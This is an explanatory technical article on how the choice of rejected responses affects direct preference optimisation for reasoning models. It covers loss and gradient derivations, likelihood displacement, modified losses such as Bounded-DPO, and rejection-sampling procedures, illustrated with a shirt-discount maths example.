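# Choosing rejected responses when training reasoning models with direct preference optimisation

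## Preference pairs for step-by-step reasoning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response that training should make more likely, and a rejected response that training should make less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to fit models to human preferences in tasks such as summarising and dialogue. Developers have since applied it to mathematics and programming, where the chosen response is normally a correct solution and the rejected response a wrong one. Because a problem can have many wrong solutions, developers have to decide which ones to include. They can sample them from the model itself, take them from a weaker model, select them with a scoring model, or create them by adding errors to correct solutions. Experiments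 published in 2025 and 2026 have given conflicting results about which of these teaches the model the most.

DPO comes late in a model's training. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, notes that a base model given a question about the capital of Italy may well continue with another quiz question. Supervised fine-tuning comes next, and in this stage developers train the model to imitate good responses to prompts. For a reasoning model, those responses include a reasoning trace, the working that the model writes out before its final answer. Traces get long, and when the Allen Institute for AI trained the open reasoning models described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the responses in the last stage averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

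Imitation training shows the model only good solutions. A preference pair adds a bad solution to the same problem, so developers need a way to tell them apart. In mathematics and code, they mostly use an outcome check, which automatically compares the final answer with a known answer or runs the program against unit tests. The maths check in *Olmo 3* normalises the answer, compares it with the reference answer using algebra software, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

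When a prompt has no such test, a judge or a reward model can evaluate the responses instead. A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a Swiss family of open models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) had a 235-billion-parameter judge grade responses from one to five on four qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and averaged the grades. A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical quality score.

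### The DPO loss

The loss is easiest to understand by way of the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that the chosen response y⁺ beats the rejected response y⁻:

```
P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers train the reward model by minimising −log of this probability over many pairs. In the older recipe a stage of reinforcement learning followed, which pushed the language model towards high scores while a penalty of strength β held it near its starting point, π_ref. That second stage has an exact solution on paper. The best model gives each response its old probability, multiplied by an exponential of its score:

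```
π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

r(x, y) = β · log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

The second line is the first one solved for the score. Z(x) sums over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone and so drops out of the difference between two scores. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the language model itself in the place of the reward model and train it on the pairs directly:

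```
margin = log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) )

loss   = −log σ( β · margin )
```

In these two lines, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole response. It is the product of the response's token probabilities, which the logarithm turns into a sum over tokens. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. Each logarithm of a ratio measures how much more likely a response has become since then. The margin is the rise in the chosen response's log-probability minus the rise in the rejected response's.

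At the first step the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a margin of 10 lowers the loss to 0.31 and a margin of 30 lowers it to 0.05, so training gains less and less from a pair it has already separated. A margin of 10 is a 22,000-fold shift in relative probability, but over a trace of 500 tokens it requires only a small change at each token. A β of 0.1 is common, but Xu and colleagues set it to 25 when they divided log-probabilities by response length, which makes the margins far smaller.

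Two properties of the loss matter when choosing rejected responses. First, it depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so it is the same if the chosen response gains 10 and the rejected response doesn't change, or if the chosen response loses 5 and the rejected response loses 15. Second, the loss doesn't mark where a rejected response goes wrong, so the response's correct opening lines enter the sum along with the mistake.

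### One problem and four wrong solutions

Suppose the prompt asks what a customer pays for a 40-dollar shirt after a 25% discount and then 10% tax. A correct trace calculates the discount (25% of 40 is 10), subtracts it (40 − 10 = 30), and adds the tax (30 × 1.1 = 33). Any of the following could serve as the rejected response.

| Rejected response | Answer | Fault | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
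| 25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30. Now add the tax, which | none | Stops before the end | A very small model, or any model that hits its length limit |
| The discount is 25. 40 − 25 = 15. 15 × 1.1 = 16.50. | 16.50 | Takes a percentage for dollars | A weaker model |
| 25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30. 30 × 1.1 = 32. | 32 | One altered product | A deliberate edit to a correct solution |
| 25% of 40 is 10. 40 − 10 = 30. Shops charge tax on the list price, so the tax is 4. 30 + 4 = 34. | 34 | An invented rule | A model trained to write convincing wrong solutions |

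The last column gives tendencies, and the model in training can produce all four by itself. In *Can LLMs understand Math?*, Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected failed solutions to competition problems from four models, had the models analyse their own failures, and clustered the results into seven kinds of error. Four of these fit the four shirt solutions fairly well: failing to reach an answer, partly misunderstanding the question, making arithmetic errors, and applying the right method wrongly. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) has a finer list of about twenty kinds, including misread conditions, miscalculations and misapplied formulas.

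The mix of errors varies by source. The French developer Mistral AI found in *Ministral 3* (2026) that plain supervised fine-tuning left its 3-billion-parameter model repeating itself and sometimes never finishing, much like the unfinished shirt solution. By contrast, a model that has already trained on a strong teacher's solutions tends to make near misses, as Cai, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), so its own wrong answers should look more like 32 or 34 than 16.50. Judges and reward models, in this role, only choose among responses that other models have written. Taking the lowest-scoring response will usually select the unfinished solution or 16.50, while taking the highest-scoring wrong answer will more often select 34.

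The choice arises because the outcome check gives all four responses the same 0, regardless of how they are wrong. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, criticise rejection sampling for this. In this usual procedure, developers sample the model several times and sort the responses with an outcome check. The paper includes an example in which a reward model scores a correct solution at 3.21, an ordinary wrong sample at −3.13, and a wrong solution written to be plausible at 3.34, above the correct one. This is a single example chosen to make the point, but it shows how widely reward scores can differ between two responses with the same label.

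The check can also fail for chosen responses. A trace that wrongly calculates 25% of 40 as 8, then adds a tax of 1 to the remaining 32, passes because its final answer is still 33.

The kind of error in the rejected responses affects the results of DPO. Cai and colleagues kept the prompts, chosen responses and training schedule fixed and changed only the source of the rejected responses. Accuracy on programming problems varied by up to 5.8 points.

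### Where DPO stands in 2026

Most developers of reasoning models now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Di and colleagues call the dominant approach. The model attempts each problem several times, an outcome check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt's score with its group's average. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already described reinforcement learning as prevailing, but they also found that training on correct samples alone performed nearly as well as GRPO.

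Several recent open models were trained without DPO. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), from November, describes a heavy stage of supervised fine-tuning followed by 200 steps of reinforcement learning on checked answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same approach for Mellum 2 and explains that every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, which avoided the need for a separate reward model and the noise it would introduce.

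The main argument for DPO is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model has to keep writing new responses, one token at a time. DPO trains on pairs that already exist, so its compute needs are similar to those of supervised fine-tuning, according to the analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning used 20 machines to write responses and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO, an earlier reinforcement-learning algorithm, took about 28 hours on two.

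In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, using several rounds of DPO on preference pairs whose answers had been checked. The model averaged 48.2 on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.8 and 47.7 for two models trained by reinforcement learning.

Fixed data is also convenient because developers can inspect the pairs, filter them, publish them and train on them again. However, DPO cannot try out behaviour that is missing from its dataset. If no pair contains the invented tax rule, training cannot directly discourage it. Repeated rounds with fresh samples reduce this limitation but lose some of the saving.

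Other developers use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* applies DPO first. It notes that most recent work on reasoning models had left out preference training, treating it as a tool for matching human taste, and argues for using DPO to improve reasoning itself. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. A much longer run of reinforcement learning later raised its score to 78.1%. The 7-billion-parameter version lost two points on the MATH benchmark at the DPO stage but regained them afterwards.

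DPO after reinforcement learning is mostly used to improve how the model converses. *Ministral 3* ends its reasoning recipe with online DPO for this purpose. The current model generates new responses during training, and a reward model ranks them. Any response stuck in an endless loop automatically becomes the rejected one. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar last step, which retains mathematical ability but doesn't improve it.

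Xu and colleagues also aimed at general qualities, but maths scores still rose by 4.1 points for the smaller Apertus model and 4.8 for the larger. They trained with the models' thinking mode switched off, and Mistral AI removed the reasoning trace from each response before passing it to the reward model. Among these production models, then, only Olmo 3 was clearly trained on pairs selected for the quality of their reasoning, so most of the evidence on how to choose rejected traces has to come from research experiments on small and medium-sized models.

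### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in those experiments.

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, much like the shirt.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students with 30 problems a year.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, often in a smaller selection called GPQA-Diamond.

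AIME has so few problems that each is worth more than three points. Researchers therefore sample k answers to each problem and report the average accuracy, called avg@k, but the scores are still noisy. The Olmo 3 team evaluated 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 0.25 points on MATH, 0.54 on the 2024 AIME with 32 samples per problem, and 1.48 on GPQA. A one-point gain on GPQA from a single run is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Easier tests are less useful for comparing rejected responses because scores are already high. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 95.6% on MATH before training on preference pairs, which left very little room for improvement.

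## How a rejected response changes the DPO update

Training changes a model in small steps, each of which follows the slope of the loss. For DPO this slope, the gradient, splits into a weight and a direction. Differentiating the loss for one pair with respect to the model's parameters gives:

```
gradient of loss = −β · σ( −β · margin ) · ( g⁺ − g⁻ )

g⁺ = ∇ log π(y⁺|x)        g⁻ = ∇ log π(y⁻|x)
```

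Here g⁺ is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and g⁻ is the same for the rejected response. A training step moves against the gradient, so it adds g⁺ and subtracts g⁻. Both get the same weight, σ(−β × margin).

At the first step the margin is 0 for every pair, so every weight is one half. A wrong solution that differs from the correct one by a single digit therefore starts with the same weight as gibberish. The weights separate later, as the margins change. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 10 and to 0.05 at a margin of 30, so a pair whose margin grows slowly keeps a higher weight for longer.

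How fast the margin grows depends on the two directions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out approximately what one step does:

```
change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )
change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )
change in margin    ≈ C · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²
```

C is the step size times β times the weight. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. For example, suppose that ‖g⁺‖² is 4, ‖g⁻‖² is 9, and only the angle between the gradients varies.

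| Cosine between the gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nearly unrelated) | +3.4 | −8.4 | +11.8 |
| 0.8 (similar) | −0.8 | −4.2 | +3.4 |

(Changes in log-probability, in units of C.)

The margin must grow in both rows because its change is a square. With similar gradients it grows less than a third as fast, so the weight decays more slowly. The chosen response also becomes less likely, although the developer intended to make it more likely.

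### One changed number in the shirt solution

Take the correct shirt solution and the version with one altered product, and let both continue after the number. One ends "30 × 1.1 = 33 dollars, tax included" and the other "30 × 1.1 = 32 dollars, tax included". Suppose for simplicity that each number is a single token, and call everything before it c. A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the difference between the two responses has three parts:

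```
log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) =  0                                            (shared beginning)
                       + log π(33 | c) − log π(32 | c)                (the changed number)
                       + log π(ending | c, 33) − log π(ending | c, 32)
```

In the shared beginning, the model predicts the same tokens from the same context, so the terms cancel exactly. (The opening's probability can still drift a little, since the rest of the update changes parameters that the model also uses there.)

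The contrast between the chosen and rejected responses comes from the changed number. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so log π(33) − log π(32) equals the score of 33 minus the score of 32. A training step raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount, but the two log-probabilities change by different amounts. Suppose the model already gives 33 a probability of 0.90 and 32 a probability of 0.05. Shifting each score by a small amount ε raises the log-probability of 33 by 0.15ε and lowers that of 32 by 1.85ε. Because 33 is already likely, its probability has little room to rise, and most of the change comes from making 32 less likely.

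The effect on the ending is harder to predict because the same words follow different numbers. Suppose the model gives "dollars" a probability of 0.95 after 33 in the correct solution and 0.90 after 32 in the rejected one. A less expected token has a larger gradient, so DPO pushes "dollars" down after 32 slightly more strongly than it pushes it up after 33. Because the model handles these nearly identical contexts with largely the same parameters, the downward push can outweigh the upward one in both, making "dollars" slightly less likely even in the correct solution.

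Yuan and colleagues proved a version of this for pairs that differ in one token, assuming that the shared later tokens are at least as likely after the chosen response's token as after the rejected one's. In their simplified model, training doesn't change the probability of the chosen response's tokens before the difference, but raises it at the differing token and lowers it afterwards. The longer the shared ending, the more the probability of the whole chosen response falls. They checked this by training GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

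If this carries over to longer solutions, the position of an error matters as well as its size. When the only change is to a product at the end, the two responses share no text after the error, so the update concentrates on the mistake. When a developer changes a number in the first line and copies the rest unaltered, the responses share nearly the whole solution after the error. Naturally sampled mistakes should fall somewhere between, because a model that has written a wrong number usually carries it into the next calculation, so some of the later text differs too.

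### A rejected response with little in common

If the rejected response is instead "The discount is 25. 40 − 25 = 15. 15 × 1.1 = 16.50.", it diverges from the correct solution at the first word, so almost nothing cancels. The update makes "The discount is" less likely as an opening, although a correct solution could begin that way. It also lowers the probability of the correct multiplication, 15 × 1.1 = 16.50, along with that of the actual mistake, treating a percentage as dollars.

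One such pair does little harm. But if every rejected response in a dataset comes from the same weaker model, that model's habits appear in every pair, while the mathematical mistakes differ from one problem to the next. The model being trained can then widen the margins by learning to avoid a style of opening, a way of formatting equations or a drift off topic. Once the margins are wide, the pairs have small weights in the update, and the model can learn little from them about percentages.

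Length has a similar effect, because a longer response contributes more terms to the sum. The unfinished shirt solution ends with "Now add the tax, which", and DPO makes these words less likely even though they are harmless. The fault is the missing answer, which no token in the rejected response represents.

One advantage of unrelated responses is that their gradients interfere less with each other. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 large write 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" and compared the gradients of all 120 pairs. The cosines were close to zero, as in the first row of the table above. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found cosines near 1 for some of the identical tokens in their sentiment pairs. Researchers have used the same kind of first-order approximation to estimate how useful rejected responses from weaker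 models are.

A wrong solution worded much like the correct one makes the DPO update more specific than an unrelated wrong solution does, but it carries a greater risk of also making the correct solution less likely. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these effects matters more for accuracy.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen response becomes less likely while the DPO loss improves. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response, a correct solution, by 2 and that of the rejected response by 12. The margin is then 10 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313, but the chosen response is 7.4 times less likely than before training.

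The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability these two lose goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to substantially worse ones. In the shirt example, a benign shift would favour the same calculation in different words, and a catastrophic one would favour a third answer such as 34. The fall in log-probability doesn't show which kind of shift occurred. Over a trace of 500 tokens, a fall of 2 averages only 0.004 per token, which might just reflect a change of phrasing.

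*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to make models worse at maths and reasoning, and points out that only a few responses to such prompts are correct. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that late in DPO training the chosen responses stopped gaining while the rejected ones fell drastically. It concludes that ranking one response above another is not enough for problems with objectively right answers.

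In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct count of how response likelihoods change during DPO. They trained reasoning models to write shorter traces and tracked 1,000 preference pairs. Both responses became less likely in 75.4% of pairs, and both became more likely in 21.2%. In only 3.4% did the chosen response become more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. With one dataset of this kind, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy also fell, from 54.8% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH-500. However, the chosen responses were short correct traces and many rejected ones were long correct traces, so these figures may overstate the problem for pairs of right and wrong solutions.

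### Which pairs cause displacement

Several papers blame pairs with similar responses, but they measure similarity differently, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes. Arka Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO-Positive loss in 2024, used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. By this measure, the shirt pair with one altered number is about as close as two different solutions can be.

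Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor guide. They proposed a score based on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. If H⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one, the score is:

```
CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²
```

CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity) has the same form as g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² in Yuan and colleagues' equations, where the probability of the chosen response falls if that expression is positive. CHES uses hidden states instead of gradients, so it takes little compute to calculate.

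To test whether CHES scores predict displacement, Razin and colleagues picked groups of 512 pairs from general chat data at five levels of similarity and trained a separate model on each group. Groups with higher CHES scores always showed more displacement. Training on high-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. When the researchers grouped pairs by edit distance instead, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every group.

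This weakens the case against similar wording, though perhaps not for reasoning, because even the closest pairs in chat data probably share less text than two solutions that differ by one number. Length also affects the score. For Llama-3-8B on one dataset, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. A long wrong answer could therefore cause displacement even if it looks nothing like the correct solution.

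Displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time to prefer one short answer over another. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Yuan and colleagues had proved that the chosen response's probability rises in the single-token case, but they held the hidden states fixed and assumed that the model spread its probability evenly over a set of tokens. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the hidden states can change, and the update moves them along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If these vectors are similar, their difference may be largely unrelated to the chosen token. The vectors for 33 and 32 are presumably similar too, so displacement may also occur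 with a pair that differs only in its final number.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute part of the problem to interactions between pairs. One step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely, but one step on a whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely. They attribute this to correlations in meaning, because an update for one response also changes the probability of similar responses. In a maths dataset, making a wrong solution to one percentage problem less likely could therefore do the same to a correct solution to another.

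The most serious damage in these experiments occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and DPO cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. In reasoning data, an outcome check normally ensures that one response is right and the other wrong. This avoids the closest equivalent of pairing two refusals, but it doesn't ensure that the two responses' hidden states differ much.

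### Losses that protect the chosen response

Instead of filtering pairs, developers can change the loss. The simplest change adds the ordinary loss from supervised fine-tuning, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response:

```
loss = −log σ( β · margin ) − α · log π(y⁺|x)
```

The chosen gradient now has the coefficient β × weight + α, while the rejected gradient keeps β × weight. With β at 0.1, β × weight is 0.05 at the first step. If α is 1, the chosen gradient counts 21 times as much as the rejected one, and the imbalance grows as the weight decays. This imbalance may be too large when the two responses are similar. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, an α between about 0.01 and 0.04 makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely at the first step. A larger α makes both more likely, because learning to imitate the correct solution also raises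 the probability of similar responses. Dividing the added term by response length weakens it greatly, so values of α from different papers aren't always comparable. RISE, a method that trains on errors written into correct solutions, uses an adaptive strength for this term.

DPO-Positive leaves the loss alone until the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, and then subtracts a penalty of strength λ from the margin:

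```
loss = −log σ( β · [ margin − λ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x) ) ) ] )
```

While the penalty is active, the chosen response's gradient is weighted 1 + λ times as heavily as the rejected response's. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that this discourages the chosen response's probability from falling but does little to raise it. Once that probability is back at its starting value, training can still lower the loss just by making the rejected response less likely.

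Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the loss can gain that way. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the current and reference models:

```
π_mix(y⁻|x) = μ · π(y⁻|x) + (1 − μ) · π_ref(y⁻|x)

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_mix(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )
```

With μ at 0.5, the mixture is always at least half of the rejected response's original probability, so the rejected response can contribute at most 0.69 to the bracket. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that if there is a single pair and the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − μ of its original probability.

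The worked example shows how the losses differ. The chosen log-probability has fallen by 2, the rejected by 12, and β is 0.1.

| Loss | Change in the loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.38 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 0.1 | −0.18 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | +1.62 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0 |
| Bounded-DPO, μ = 0.5 | +0.07 |

A weak likelihood term still counts this outcome as an improvement. Bounded-DPO counts it as slightly worse than no training at all.

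Cho and colleagues compared the four losses on Qwen2.5 models. They tested maths on GSM8K and instruction-following on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check.

| Loss | GSM8K, 0.5B model | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.91 | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 | 26.46 | 72.46 |
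| Bounded-DPO | 29.95 | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Bounded-DPO came first in every column, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so each maths score has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. Its lead over plain DPO is suggestive, but its lead over DPO-Positive could easily be noise. Cho and colleagues also did not test the 7-billion-parameter model on maths.

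The likelihood term looks better in *ChainPrune*, where adding it to DPO on the same pairs raised accuracy from 51.3% to 55.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 90.4% to 92.8% on MATH-500, averaged over 16 runs. Before DPO, the model scored 54.8% and 92.4%, so most of the gain was recovery of accuracy that DPO alone had lost. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the term also prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further.

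These losses also change how much the choice of rejected response can matter. In Bounded-DPO with μ at 0.5, the rejected gradient starts at half its usual strength and has almost vanished once the response is 20 times less likely than it was at the start of training. Results from comparing rejected responses under plain DPO may therefore not hold for a loss that relies mainly on the chosen response.

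### Whether chosen or rejected quality matters more

Cho and colleagues argue that the rejected response dominates the DPO loss. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits the result, and that the quality of the rejected ones may not always be critical.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because one is about log-probabilities and the other is about the quality of what the model writes. In one of Cho and colleagues' illustrations, the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. If their log-probabilities again fall by 2 and 12 respectively, the rejected response's log-probability falls six times as far. But its probability can fall by at most 0.1, while the chosen response's probability falls by 0.35.

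Morimura and colleagues use this to argue that the quality of the chosen response matters in general. If the two gradients are about equally long and nearly orthogonal, a step changes the chosen response's probability δ times as much as the rejected response's, where δ is the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected response's. They also argue that when DPO wrongly suppresses a good response, the model can usually still produce many other good ones, but when it promotes a bad response, that response takes probability away from all the good ones.

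Both arguments are weaker when the wrong solution is worded much like the correct one. The gradients of the two solutions are then clearly related, and a mistake that the model often makes may be about as likely as the correct solution, which would put δ close to 1. Maths problems also have fewer good alternative responses than open-ended chat.

The experiments suggest that better chosen responses improve DPO, but they don't isolate this effect well. Morimura and colleagues found that DPO did worse on a dataset of mixed quality than on a high-quality one. To make the high-quality data, they took the best of 16 samples as the chosen response and a random one of the others as the rejected response. For the low-quality half of the mixture, they used the better and worse of two samples. For the smallest model, the chosen responses in the high-quality data had an average reward score 1.2 higher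 than those in the low-quality data, but the rejected responses also scored 0.4 higher, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses was wider.

Kim and colleagues improved the chosen responses in a chat dataset by sampling from the model and keeping the response with the highest reward score. The resulting model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. A second round, which sampled from the improved model and continued its training, brought this to 58.6%. In their theoretical analysis of a simple linear model, taking the best of several samples also helps, but part of the advantage disappears as the model nears its target.

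The two papers differ more clearly on contrast, the gap in quality between the responses. In Kim and colleagues' linear model, the upper limit on the gradient's size grows with the expected distance between the two responses, so more contrast can mean a stronger signal. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* says some contrast is necessary but predicts limited benefit from making the rejected response even worse. It suggests that contrast helps mainly because developers who look for a wide gap end up with higher-quality chosen responses.

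For reasoning models, checking outcomes already removes most of the bad chosen responses, except those that reach the right answer by faulty steps. Developers therefore have less to gain from improving the chosen responses than they would in chat. Cai and colleagues varied only the rejected responses in their programming experiments, and their results are hard to reconcile with the view that the quality of rejected responses barely matters.

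## The model's own wrong answers

The easiest source of wrong solutions is the model being trained. Developers don't need a second model, and the mistakes they collect are ones this model makes. They usually collect them by rejection sampling.

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer and sample K solutions. Published experiments have used a K of anywhere from 8 to 100. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, has to be high enough for the solutions to differ.
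2. Run the outcome check on each solution.
3. Drop the problem if all K solutions are right or all K are wrong.
4. Pair a right solution with a wrong one.
5. Train on the pairs with DPO, using the model that wrote them as the reference model.

For the shirt problem with a K of 8, the model might write five solutions that end in 33, two that end in 34 and one that stops early. That gives five candidates for the chosen response and three for the rejected one. Some developers then repeat the cycle with the newly trained model, which keeps the pairs on-policy, meaning they come from the model being trained and not from an older version or another source.

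### How many problems give a pair

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The third step drops the problem with probability p^K (all right) plus (1 − p)^K (all wrong), so:

```
chance of a pair = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
```

| p | Pair, K = 8 | Pair, K = 30 | Only one wrong sample, among problems with a pair (K = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
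| 0.05 | 34% | 79% | almost never |
| 0.50 | 99% | almost 100% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 83% | 99.9% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 26% | 97% |

The procedure therefore favours problems that the model solves about half the time, and the selection shifts towards harder problems as the model improves. If half the problems in a dataset have a p of 0.5 and the other half a p of 0.05, then with eight samples per problem, three quarters of the problems that give a pair come from the easier half. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.5, three quarters come from the harder half in the next round. The selection acts as an automatic curriculum only while the dataset still has problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

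The last column matters for the choice of rejected responses. When the model solves a problem 95% of the time, there is usually only one wrong sample, so the developer has no choice to make. A rule for picking the best wrong answer therefore only makes a difference on problems of medium or high difficulty, or with a much larger K.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran into this shortage on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The number of training pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to about 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the improving model gave too few wrong answers. It fell in the third round even though they raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3. A higher temperature produces more mistakes, but some may be ones the model would hardly ever make at its normal setting.

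Developers can also use a reference solution as the chosen response when all of the model's samples are wrong. For grade-school problems, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the candidates for the chosen response, so only problems with no wrong samples dropped out and the chance of a pair became 1 − p^K. *CoME* (2026), which trains agents for mobile devices, also uses the reference solution when all attempts are wrong. When all are right, it rejects one that reached the right result through invalid intermediate steps, which an outcome check alone could not identify.

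### Choosing among several wrong samples

Most studies pick the wrong answers at random or nearly so. Pang and colleagues went through the lists of right and wrong solutions in parallel, returning to the top of a list when it ran out, until they had ten pairs per problem. If a problem had only one wrong sample among 30, that sample was the rejected response in all ten pairs. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used each solution at most once and matched each right solution with the wrong one at the greatest edit distance from it, to avoid pairs with very similar wording.

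Another option is to reject the most frequent wrong answer. Suppose 16 attempts at the shirt problem give 33 six times, 34 five times, 32 twice, 16.50 twice and no answer once. A random draw from the ten failed attempts selects a solution ending in 34 half the time, while the frequency rule always does. The rationale is that the invented tax rule causes more of this model's wrong answers than any other mistake, so making it less likely should help most. The frequency rule picks only an answer, so the developer still has to choose among the five traces that end in 34.

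In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this rule, with 16 samples per question, to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to recall facts without reasoning. On three of their four benchmarks, DPO raised accuracy by an average of about one point and reinforcement learning by about ten. Neither method helped on the fourth. These results are weak evidence about the rule itself, because Yang and colleagues did not compare it with a random choice, and their chosen response was the dataset's answer rather than one of the model's own.

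If the reference answer is wrong, the most frequent "wrong" answer may well be the correct one, and under this rule DPO then trains the model against it. Choosing among the "wrong" answers at random would reject the correct one less often.

A developer can instead rank the samples with a reward model. Tu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-7B, and the average score was within one point of the score for random pairs.

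### Errors in the labels

The outcome check compares final answers, so it can mark sound solutions as wrong and flawed ones as correct. Even a correct label can provide little information about the mistake for the model to learn from.

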